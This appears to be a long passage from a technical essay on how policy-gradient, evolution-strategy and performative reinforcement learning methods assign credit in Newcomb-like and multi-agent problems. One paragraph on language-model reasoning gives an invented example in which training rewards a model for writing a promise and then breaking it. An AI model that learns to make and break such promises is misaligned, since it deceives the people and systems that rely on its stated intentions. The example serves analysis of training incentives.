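With the simulated run in the log, the problem has the same structure as the absent-minded driver's, where one entry of the policy governs two draws. If the driver continues with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p − 3p². REINFORCE's average estimate equals the slope of this payoff, 4 − 6p, so it leads to the best policy, p = 2/3. REINFORCE adds up contributions from every visit in the log, so on average it follows the same slope as a causal thirder. In other problems, it can settle on a policy that is not the best, because, as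 Tewolde and colleagues note, the expected return under imperfect recall is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and such a function can have several peaks.

The log must also record the action the agent drew, which may differ from the one the environment carries out. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) includes an experiment with three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The environment uses the policy's probabilities and tends to carry out the actions that the policy makes unlikely. REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently there from the other algorithms in the study. In a simpler, invented case, there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the environment always carries out the opposite of the one the agent draws. The expected return therefore has a slope of −1 with respect to the probability of drawing the valuable action. REINFORCE estimates this slope correctly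 if the log records the action the agent drew. If the log instead records the action the environment carried out, the estimate is +1 when the two actions are equally likely, and training drives the reward to zero.

### When the agent has already seen the reward

In the table above, using the full return helped with the foreseen draw partly because the agent did not see the payment before choosing. An agent usually knows its past rewards. If each action still has the probability that the policy gives it after a history that includes those rewards, they add only variance to the gradient estimate.

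In the employer example, the employer pays 10 in advance if it predicts that the agent will do a job once paid. The job costs the agent 3.6 after discounting. Suppose the agent does the job with probability p when paid, and the chance of payment is 0.1 + 0.8p, which matches the 90 per cent accuracy of the original example. At p = 0.5, the true slope of the expected return is 4.76, the sum of −1.8 from the cost of the job and 6.56 from the employer's response. REINFORCE estimates only the −1.8, whether or not it includes the payment in the return, because every decision in the log follows the same payment of 10.

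An employer that foresaw the draw itself would change this. At p = 0.5 it would mostly pay agents who were about to do the job, so 90 per cent of paid agents in the log would do it, although the policy says 50 per cent. The scores would no longer average to zero after payment, and the full return would again give 4.76. The deciding factor is therefore whether the payment carries information about the draw that the agent lacks. (All these figures extend an invented example.)

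### Training on counterfactual mugging

Suppose a developer trains an agent on counterfactual mugging for many episodes, with a new coin toss each time. On tails, which is half the episodes, the agent pays 100 with probability p. On heads it makes no decision and receives 10,000 with probability p. The expected return is therefore 4,950p, which has a slope of 4,950. REINFORCE's estimate of that slope averages −50, because heads episodes contain no score to multiply by the reward and only the tails payments contribute. Starting from p = 0.5, training moves the agent toward refusing, and its average return falls from 2,475 to 0.

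Using the full return makes no difference, since the 10,000 never appears in an episode where the agent chooses. Collecting more episodes does not help either. The large rewards on heads become rarer as the agent learns to refuse, but the algorithm's updates do not account for this effect.

The result changes if Omega predicts by running the policy on the tails input and the log includes that run. On heads, the simulated choice to pay then earns 10,000, which adds 5,000 to the slope. Real choices contribute −50, so the total slope is 4,950. The learner still observes a loss of 100 every time it really pays, but it learns to pay because the simulated and real choices share one entry in the policy and the average covers both heads and tails.

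An incomplete log may be enough. If the log includes a random fraction f of Omega's runs, the average estimate is −50 + 5,000f, which is positive when f is above 1 per cent. The same calculation for Newcomb's problem gives −5 + 10f, so the log must include more than half of the predictor's runs. These are again calculations, and they assume that the agent cannot tell which runs the log will include.

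A developer who writes the training environment can arrange this, because the environment's code calls the policy. Outside training, other people and programs may predict the agent without leaving a record. An agent trained on logged predictions might still pay in those cases, since a neural network uses the same weights for many inputs. But if training continues on cases without logged predictions, and the network can distinguish them from the logged ones, each unlogged case pushes it toward refusing.

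*Partial Agency* describes a similar fragility in networks that learn to answer questions. A network might happen to give a slightly worse answer to one question because that makes a later question easier. But success on the later question also strengthens parts of the network that did not contribute to it. Parts that don't produce the worse answer do better on the first question and benefit equally on the second, so they tend to become dominant.

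### How language-model training assigns credit

Developers now use policy gradients to train large language models, which write text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token counts as an action. In many tasks the only reward comes at the end, such as one for correctly answering a mathematics problem, and the training method has to spread that reward over the tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this credit-assignment problem, reports that a single response can run from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns can exceed 100,000 tokens.

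Two common methods assign credit to tokens differently. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) estimates a separate *advantage* for each token, which is how much better things went than a learned baseline predicted. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives that advantage. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most training methods for language models propagate reward over the full episode in this way, because the rewards are sparse and depend on the outcome.

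GRPO gives a whole response one score, which resembles crediting every action with the full return. When the only reward comes at the end, the full return and the reward-to-go are the same, because there are no past rewards to include. They differ only when some rewards arrive earlier. GRPO's single score would then correctly credit a token for an earlier payment that depended on a prediction of that token, as the full return does for the action in Newcomb's problem.

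GRPO does not supply the response term. Suppose a model faces Newcomb's problem, and a predictor reads the model's action probabilities and sets the contents of the opaque box once for a group of four responses. Two responses take one box and two take both. They earn 10, 10, 15 and 15 if the box is full, and 0, 0, 5 and 5 if it is empty. GRPO's advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 in both cases, because subtracting the group's average removes the part of the reward that depends on the policy as a whole. GRPO therefore teaches two-boxing. If the predictor foresees each response separately, the rewards are 10, 10, 5 and 5, the advantages change sign, and GRPO teaches one-boxing.

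A language model's written reasoning makes part of its policy visible, and ordinary credit assignment can work on that part because the reasoning consists of logged tokens. Suppose a predictor fills the box whenever the model first writes that it will take only one. A response that writes this and keeps to it earns 10, one that writes it and then takes both boxes earns 15, and one that writes nothing and takes both earns 5. Training will reward making the promise and then breaking it. If predictors later stop trusting the model's promises, that loss is a response to the policy, and the gradient misses it again. (The example is invented.)

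Much recent work aims to replace the single score with separate credit for tokens, segments or turns. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. The main reason it gives for them is that one wrong tool call on the third turn of a long task receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several remedies. SPO gives each segment of a response its own advantage. PRIME derives a reward for each token by comparing its probability under a model trained on outcomes with its probability under a fixed reference model. GRPO-VPS tracks how likely the correct answer becomes at each segment boundary. For tasks with many turns, *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes methods that compare actions taken from the same repeated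 state, and others that add a reward at each turn.

These methods try to measure what an action contributed while everything else stays fixed. Zhang makes the idea exact by defining credit as the average difference in return between the action taken and a reference action. Both start from the same restored state, and both continue under the same policy. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the restored state includes a box that is already full or empty, so two-boxing always receives 5 more. This holds even when the predictor foresees the draw, because replacing the action after the prediction breaks the connection between them. In that case, perfect credit for the individual action would teach two-boxing, while the cruder score for the whole response would teach one-boxing. (This application is an inference from Zhang's definition, not a result in the survey.)

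Zhang also proves that records of text, actions and rewards are not always enough to determine even the sign of an action's credit. In the proof, a hidden fair coin decides the action and the reward is always 1. The first action is better on average by one half in one possible world and worse by one half in another, yet both worlds produce the same records. The same problem arises when the agent and a predictor both use a hidden random seed, because the records do not show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

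Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, seven explicitly address cases where one agent's action changes what another agent does next. In those cases, the influence still starts with an action recorded in the log. Evidence of how others respond to the policy itself comes from comparing batches of episodes collected under different policies, which can show, for example, that average return falls as a model learns to take both boxes. GRPO doesn't use this comparison, because it compares each response only with others from the same group.

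## Can a learner compare whole policies directly?

A learner can try one policy for a while, record its total return, try another, and keep whichever earned more. This method is called *direct policy search*. It needs no theory of how the environment responds, because the measured return already reflects that response.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 when full and the transparent box holds 5. A learner that tries each policy in turn earns 10 a round from always one-boxing and 5 from always two-boxing, so it keeps the one-boxing policy. It never compares the payoffs of the two actions while the predictor expects one-boxing, which is the comparison that misleads learners of action values.

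### What a fair trial requires

The method works only if the environment responds to the candidate policy while that policy is being tried. Suppose the predictor last read the learner's policy a year ago. Its expectation y then stays fixed while the learner varies its own behaviour x, so the return 5 − 5x + 10y is always 5 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing. If the predictor instead bases y on a weighted average of the candidate policy and last year's, one-boxing wins the trial only when the candidate has more than half the weight.

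A slow predictor causes similar trouble. Suppose the learner alternates between the two policies in trials of m rounds, and the predictor takes k rounds to notice each switch. One-boxing earns nothing for the first k rounds, while two-boxing earns 15. One-boxing comes out ahead only if k is less than a quarter of m, so the learner should run long trials or discard the opening rounds. (These thresholds are calculations from Bell and colleagues' payoffs, not published results.)

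Comparing policies directly also requires the predictor to know, before it fills the box, which candidate the learner has picked. If the learner picks at random and the predictor knows only the odds, the box is equally likely to be full whichever candidate comes up. Each candidate policy is then just an action in a larger Newcomb problem, and two-boxing looks better again.

Finally, the record must cover every episode of the trial. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying earns −100 on tails and 10,000 on heads. A developer who kept only the episodes in which Omega asks for money would see only losses. In a complete record, one heads outweighs up to 99 tails. After seven episodes, paying would therefore look worse than refusing only if all seven tosses came up tails, which has a 1 in 128 chance.

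### A bandit over a list of policies

If there are only a few candidates, the learner can treat each as one arm of a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines with unknown payouts:

1. List the candidate policies and keep an average return for each.
2. Pick a candidate, usually the one with the highest average but sometimes another.
3. Follow it for a whole episode, in an environment that can respond to it.
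4. Add the episode's total return to that candidate's average, and go back to step 2.

The learner has to observe only which policy it followed and what the episode earned. It needs no record of states, actions or probabilities.

Comparing whole policies directly can take many episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of s and two policies differ by Δ on average, each policy needs about 8s²/Δ² episodes for the difference to be twice its standard error. With s = 10 and Δ = 1, that is 800 episodes per policy. At that rate, testing every deterministic policy in a problem with twenty states and two actions per state would take about 839 million episodes.

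The list must also contain a good policy. In Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing both earn 0 when Death reads the candidate policy. The best policy is to toss a coin, and the learner will find it only if somebody put it on the list.

### Evolution strategies

A neural network has far too many possible settings to list. *Evolution strategies* (ES) instead test random variations on the current policy. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models. Each iteration has four steps:

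1. Draw N random vectors ε₁, …, ε_N, each with one normally distributed number per parameter of the model.
2. Make N copies of the model, giving copy n the parameters θ + σε_n, where σ (sigma) sets the size of the variation.
3. Run each copy on the task and record its total reward R_n.
4. Rescale the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then update

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ R_n ε_n.

The update moves θ toward copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The learning rate α includes a factor of 1/σ. If that factor is restored and raw rewards replace the rescaled ones, the average update is the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the expected reward averaged over the random variations.

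In Newcomb's problem, a model might one-box with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), starting at θ = 0. ES tests two copies, at θ = 0.4 and θ = −0.4, which one-box with probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. If each copy faces a predictor that has read that copy, they earn 7.99 and 7.01 on average. The estimated slope is (7.99 − 7.01)/0.8 = 1.23, close to the true 1.25. If both face a predictor that has read only the original model, the copies earn 7.01 and 7.99, and the estimate is −1.23. ES therefore captures the response term only if the environment responds to each copy's policy rather than the original model's.

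ES compares different policies, while GRPO compares responses from a single policy. So although the rescaling in step 4 looks like GRPO's, it doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the predictor's response from the comparison, as GRPO's did. If four copies each face their own predictor, and two always one-box and two always two-box, they earn 10, 10, 5 and 5. One-boxing stays ahead after the average is subtracted. The effect of a predictor's response shared by all four copies would still cancel.

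ES can also cope with predictors that respond in jumps. In an invented case, the predictor fills the box only if p is at least 0.9. Near p = 0.5, a small change never affects the box, so even the exact gradient favours two-boxing. ES with σ = 1 rarely tests a copy beyond the threshold, and its average slope at θ = 0 is still negative, at about −0.68. With σ = 2, enough copies cross the threshold to make the slope +0.34. (All these figures are calculations.)

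In the method used by Qiu and colleagues, each copy always writes the most probable next token, so it behaves deterministically and the only randomness is in which copy is chosen. This makes the copies easy to compare, but it rules out any policy that needs to randomise. In Death in Damascus, every copy would either stay or flee for certain, so Death would meet all of them.

### How the cost of ES grows

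ES needs to observe only each copy's total reward and the random seed that produced its variation. The difficulty is that one number per copy has to guide a change in every parameter. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error for an objective that is approximately linear around the current parameters. The formula is for a version of ES that evaluates each variation with both signs, θ + σε and θ − σε. With d parameters and N such pairs, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

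(d + 1)/N

times the squared length of the true gradient. To keep the same accuracy, the number of pairs must grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

For one weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, d is about 16.8 million. With N = 30, the formula gives a typical error about 750 times as long as the gradient. An 8-billion-parameter model has many such matrices, yet Qiu and colleagues trained models of that size with 30 copies. Part of the explanation is that the errors average out when the objective is linear, so the expected improvement from a step does not depend on N, and the errors do harm only where the objective curves.

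Qiu and colleagues suggest that language models have a low *intrinsic dimension*, meaning that a few directions in parameter space account for most of what fine-tuning changes. They had no direct evidence for this, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later offered some support. It found that a small subset of the larger parameter changes produced the gains from ES, and that larger models needed fewer copies.

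It is unclear whether this would carry over to a problem like Newcomb's. A pretrained model probably already has some tendency to one-box, which a small change could strengthen. But the gain from strengthening it depends on how finely the predictor can distinguish one copy of the model from another.

### Value functions that take the policy as input

Both methods so far throw away most of what they learn from old policies. A further option is to train a second network that predicts a policy's return from a description of the policy. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) introduced such a network, which works in three stages:

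1. Collect a set of policy networks and measure each one's return.
2. Train the evaluation network to predict return from an encoding of the policy. It needs no state as input, because it predicts the return of the entire episode from the start.
3. Hold the evaluation network fixed and change the policy in the direction that raises the predicted return.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the learner measured policies with p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 in stage 1, which earn 6 and 8. The line through these points is 5 + 5p. Following the line upward takes the learner to p = 1, which it had never tried and which earns 10.

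If a network also takes the current action as input, the learner can go wrong by using it in the usual way. Even if the network's values are correct, picking the action with the higher value under a given policy selects two-boxing every time. To find the best policy, the learner has to differentiate the average value with respect to everything the policy affects, including the predictor's response.

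The main practical problem is how to describe the policy. The simplest description is the full list of its parameters, as in the parameter-based value functions of Faccio and colleagues. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) points out that these functions become hard to train when the policy has many parameters. Learners usually train on far fewer policies than states and actions, so their predictions can be badly wrong for a new policy, and following them then changes the policy in the wrong direction. *Policy Evaluation Networks* uses a shorter description called a *network fingerprint*, which records how the policy responds to a set of test inputs. Its experiments were small, though they included policies with several layers. A fingerprint would miss any difference between policies that its test inputs do not reveal, even if a predictor reacts to that difference.

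Predicting the return directly may also give a different answer from predicting what will happen and adding up the rewards. In the exchange under IAFF-User-111's draft, Christiano noted that if one model is trained to predict an average and another is trained separately to predict the probabilities that determine it, the two will not generally give consistent predictions. He expected this to matter when a model is uncertain about the agent's own behaviour, and recommended studying it further.

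### Does rewarding success lead to evidential choice?

Many learners reinforce successful actions without comparing whole policies. The simplest repeats whichever action has earned the most on average. Its average reward for one-boxing estimates the expected reward given that it one-boxes, which is the quantity evidential decision theory uses to rank actions. Caspar Oesterheld argued this in his 2018 paper *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. Albert and Heiner made a related argument in 2001.

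Such a learner one-boxes when the predictor foresees its actions accurately, because one-boxing and a full box then go together. A predictor that knows only the policy breaks this link as long as the policy stays the same. The link can return if the learner pools its records over periods when it followed different policies. Suppose it one-boxed 90 per cent of the time in one month and 10 per cent in the next:

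| | One-boxing earned | Two-boxing earned |
|---|---|---|
| Month with 90 per cent one-boxing | 9 | 14 |
| Month with 10 per cent one-boxing | 1 | 6 |
| Both months together | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing earned more in each month, but one-boxing earned more overall, because most of the one-boxing took place in the month when the box was usually full. In general, the pooled averages favour one-boxing by −5 + 10v, where v is the variance of the learner's one-boxing probability divided by the largest variance possible with the same mean. Here v is 0.64. It is 1 if every policy tried is deterministic, which is the comparison that direct policy search makes, and the gap is then the full 5. As the policy settles down, v computed over recent rounds falls toward zero and the advantage disappears. (This is a calculation from the published payoffs.)

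Evidential choice still differs from updateless choice when the agent observes something relevant before it acts. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the larger one if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. It is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent has four deterministic policies (an invented variant, with the usual payoffs):

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average return |
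|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 9 |
| Take one | Take both | 9.5 |
| Take both | Take one | 1.5 |
| Take both | Take both | 6 |

A learner that keeps separate averages for each observation finds that two-boxing earns 15 rather than 10 when the box is full, and 5 rather than 0 when it is empty, so it always takes both boxes and averages 6. A bandit algorithm that compares the four whole policies finds the one that averages 9.5. Sorting the records by observation has the same effect as updating, because it hides that a policy of taking both makes full boxes rare.

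Christiano said in the same exchange that direct policy search was the only algorithm he knew of that people used for agents that forget. He added that it is the same as updateless decision theory when episodes are independent. In the absent-minded driver problem, a search over probabilities of continuing finds the best one without estimating which intersection the driver is at.

The equivalence is limited because the search estimates each branch's probability from how often it comes up in testing. An updateless agent's prior can include a deal that happens only once, but if Omega makes a single offer, as Nesov stipulated, no trial will show the search that paying is worthwhile. Christiano's condition that episodes be independent can also fail, since one candidate's behaviour may affect the next candidate's trial.

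### Whole rule sets and single rules

Demski illustrates the drawback of judging whole policies with *classifier systems*, an old family of learning programs built from if-then rules. In one style, the program scores complete rule sets, then copies and varies the best ones. In the other, it credits individual rules: a rule that is active when reward arrives receives some of it and passes part of that back to the earlier rules that set up the conditions for it.

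The two styles produce different results in counterfactual mugging. A rule for paying on tails is active only when Omega asks for money, so crediting single rules gives it nothing but losses and removes it. Evolving whole rule sets preserves the rule, because a set that contains it averages 4,950 per episode, including the heads episodes in which the rule is inactive.

In ordinary tasks, learning from local credit is much faster. Suppose an episode activates 100 rules once each, and each rule chooses at random between a right action that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. With local credit, a single try of each action shows which is right. If the learner sees only the total, the other 99 rules add noise with a standard deviation of about 5, and by the earlier formula the learner needs about 200 episodes with each action to tell which is right. With 1,000 rules it needs about 2,000, though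 the same episodes can serve for all the rules at once. Bad rules also survive for a long time in sets that score well, because the learner copies the whole set.

Local credit assignment is faster because it assumes which rule produced which reward. That assumption is roughly right in most tasks but can be completely wrong when a predictor is involved. Scoring the whole set of rules together only requires deciding where an episode begins and ends.

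### How far do these methods scale?

Until recently, most researchers assumed that ES could not train models with billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They compared it with PPO and GRPO on seven models, using the same number of training evaluations. Four of the results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

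| Model | Before training | Better of PPO and GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The size of this lead is doubtful. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES scored 53.0 per cent and GRPO 56.4. That GRPO score is about 40 points higher than the earlier paper's on nominally the same task, which suggests that the set-up matters more than the choice between the two methods.

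Abdi and colleagues also found that training on Countdown with ES damaged an older skill. Accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell by about 10 per cent from its best level as training continued, but stayed stable under GRPO. Ba and colleagues explain the drop differently. They found that older abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible, since Abdi and colleagues trained on 200 examples. Such side effects would matter more if others respond to the policy, because a predictor may react to replies that training never tested.

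ES also seems to keep a wider range of solutions. Ba and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more, but ES more often produced at least one right answer in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on simple arithmetic problems, GRPO fell below the untrained model on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which made larger populations practical. It builds the variation for each weight matrix from two thin random matrices, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can need only 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that this adds less than 0.1 per cent to the squared error at that size. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold gain in training speed for billion-parameter models with large populations. In 12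 hours on 32 processors, they raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13 to 30 per cent for the 2024 paper and from 7 to 33 per cent for the 2025 paper. They also trained a much smaller language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 variations per update, though this took about 180 times as much processor time as ordinary training.

Kaya and Hashemi then halved the number of evaluations. EGGROLL tests each variation twice, once added and once subtracted, while their version tests it once and compares its score with the average of the others. In the same running time, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with their version reached 79.1 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 71.2 per cent with EGGROLL. On the harder MATH-500, it reached 52.8 per cent, compared with 44.7.

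None of the main experiments in these five papers used an environment that responds to the policy. A correct answer to an arithmetic problem earns the same reward whatever policy produced it. Sarkar and colleagues also trained agents for multi-agent games and simulated financial trading, where others may react to an agent's actions, but that is different from predicting its policy. The evidence that ES can train large models is good, but the claim that it would teach them to one-box depends on the mathematics and on the assumption that each copy gets its own predictor.

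## Can a learner account for how others respond to its policy?

Direct policy search learns how the environment responds to a policy by trying it, and most trials test policies that turn out worse. A learner that could estimate how the response changes with the policy could add this estimate to the ordinary policy gradient. Some researchers have tried this for environments that react to a deployed policy, and others for agents that learn alongside other learning agents.

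### Stable policies and optimal ones

Predictions can change what they predict, as when a traffic forecast changes which roads people take. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that affect their own data in this way. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to agents. One of its examples is a recommender system that changes who uses a platform and how they use it.

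Let F(x, y) again be the expected return from acting by policy x in an environment that responds to policy y. Mandal and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- A policy x is *performatively stable* if no other policy would earn more in the environment that x produces, so F(x, x) ≥ F(x′, x) for every x′.
- A policy x is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would earn more once the environment had responded to it, so F(x, x) ≥ F(x′, x′) for every x′.

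A stable policy is the same as a ratifiable one, except in states the policy never reaches. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal.

The two can also differ without a predictor. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent chooses action A with probability θ and action B otherwise. A earns 1/2 − εθ and B earns 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.2, the rewards are:

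| Probability of A | A earns | B earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

B earns more than A if the policy gives A any probability, so the only stable policy is always to choose B. But occasionally choosing A raises what B earns, and the optimal policy chooses A a quarter of the time. At that point, choosing A slightly more often would lose 0.1 per unit of probability because A earns less than B, and gain 0.1 per unit because of how others respond to the policy, so the two parts of the gradient cancel.

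### What repeated retraining finds

Developers often deploy a policy, collect data, find the best policy for the environment they observed, and deploy that one. *Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that people usually see this retraining as a nuisance, needed because the data keep changing. If the data change in response to the model, retraining can settle only at a stable point. In Newcomb's problem, retraining arrives at two-boxing after one round.

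Retraining may also never settle. In Death in Damascus, each round of retraining sends the agent to the other city. Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy under two conditions. Rewards and transition probabilities must change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the agent's behaviour. The learner's objective must also penalise concentrating on a few states and actions, and this penalty must be strong compared with the environment's sensitivity to the agent's behaviour.

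Death in Damascus shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the agent stays with probability x, and the penalty is (λ/2)(x² + (1 − x)²), where λ (lambda) sets its strength. Each retraining then multiplies the policy's distance from the fair coin toss by −10/λ. With λ = 20 the distance halves every time, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.35, then 0.575, and so on towards 0.5. With λ below 10 the swings grow until the agent again alternates between the two cities. (This is a calculation from the payoffs, not a published result.)

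The general theorem requires

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions. With ten states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0.001, λ would have to exceed about 266,000. If no reward is larger than 1, the discounted return is at most 10, so a penalty that strong would leave the rewards with almost no influence on the policy.

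The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and much weaker penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid where one agent steers towards a goal and others can override its moves by giving up some reward. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge only when the other agents responded too abruptly to the first agent's policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) later extended the convergence results to environments with very many states, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extended them to environments that adjust gradually after each deployment.

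Retraining can be good enough when the environment responds weakly to the policy. Mandal and colleagues show that, with a suitable penalty, the gap between the policy retraining finds and the optimal one shrinks to zero as the environment's sensitivities to the policy do. Newcomb's problem is far from this case because the predictor's response is worth twice as much as the transparent box.

If the environment's response changes abruptly, there may be no stable policy. This happens in the version of Death in Damascus where Death goes to Damascus only if the agent's probability of staying is at least one half. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considers learners that draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn. In the Damascus example, an agent that chooses at random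 between staying with probability 0.5 and staying with probability 0.499 earns 4.995 on average, and no fixed policy would earn more than 5 against the same movements by Death (again a calculation).

Mandal proves that a learner can always approach a mixture that passes a first-order test, meaning roughly that no small adjustment would improve it. This holds no matter how abruptly the environment responds. The stronger guarantee, that no other policy would do better, is not always possible. In one of his examples, the agent must pass through a chain of states to reach a reward, and every mixture falls short of some alternative by at least a fixed amount. Both tests leave out how the environment would respond to the alternative policy, so in Newcomb's problem a stable mixture still always takes both boxes.

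### Estimating the response

To find an optimal policy, a learner needs the response term as well. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, derive it explicitly. If π is the policy, and P and r are the transition probabilities and rewards it produces, then the gradient of the expected return is

E[ Σ γ^t ( A_t · (∇log π(a_t | s_t) + ∇log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)) + ∇r(s_t, a_t) ) ].

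A_t is the advantage of the action taken at step t. REINFORCE uses only the ∇log π term. The other two terms measure how changing the policy would alter the transitions and the rewards. In Newcomb's problem, the ∇r term contributes the +10 that REINFORCE omits.

This formula requires the gradients of P and r, which episodes recorded under one policy do not provide. Basu and colleagues work out the details for a family of environments where a known formula links the policy's parameters to the rewards and transitions. On a grid, averaged over 20 runs of 1,000 updates, their method reached a return of about 18, while the original retraining method stayed near 0. According to the paper, this kind of grid is the only benchmark available for such algorithms. The theoretical guarantee is weak because it allows a remaining gap of order 1/(1 − γ), which is as large as the highest return any policy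 could earn if rewards are at most 1.

A learner can do without a model by testing nearby policies, each in the environment that responds to it, and comparing the results, as evolution strategies do. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that such a learner reaches the optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and a penalty that favours randomness outweighs the environment's response. The number of policy evaluations grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy required, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many.

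### Learning alongside another learner

Other agents in the environment may also be learning. In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each can remember earlier rounds. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. A *naive learner* treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, and two naive learners usually end up defecting.

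Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the other player's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the players' policy parameters, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is about to take one naive learning step,

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η (eta) is player 2's learning rate and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. Player 1 then tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after that step. To a first approximation, it follows the gradient

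∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first part is the naive learner's gradient. The rest multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy by how much player 1 can alter the direction in which player 2 learns.

An invented example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability b + k if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b otherwise. Here b measures player 1's generosity and k its reciprocity. Over many rounds, the average payoffs are

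V₁ = −2 + 2q − (b + kq),

V₂ = −2 + 2(b + kq) − q.

A naive player 1 reduces both b and k, because cooperating costs it 1 each time. LOLA's extra term is zero for b, since unconditional generosity gives player 2 no reason to cooperate. For k, the extra term is 2η(2 − k). When q and k are both 0.5, the total slope for k is −0.5 + 3η, so player 1 becomes more reciprocal if η is above 1/6. Once k exceeds 1/2, player 2 gains by cooperating more.

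Foerster and colleagues gave each player five adjustable probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA players learned tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive learners. The average payoff per round was −1.06 with LOLA and −1.98 without it. When the players had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's figures fell to 66.4 per cent and −1.17.

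In a separate test, they paired different kinds of learner:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

LOLA was also tested in the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other player's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

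LOLA's main inconsistency appears when both players use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. This can push the players away from a stable outcome they have already reached. *LOQA* (2024) lists several repairs, including replacing the assumption of a naive opponent and blending LOLA with a more stable rule.

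### The opponent's learning as one long episode

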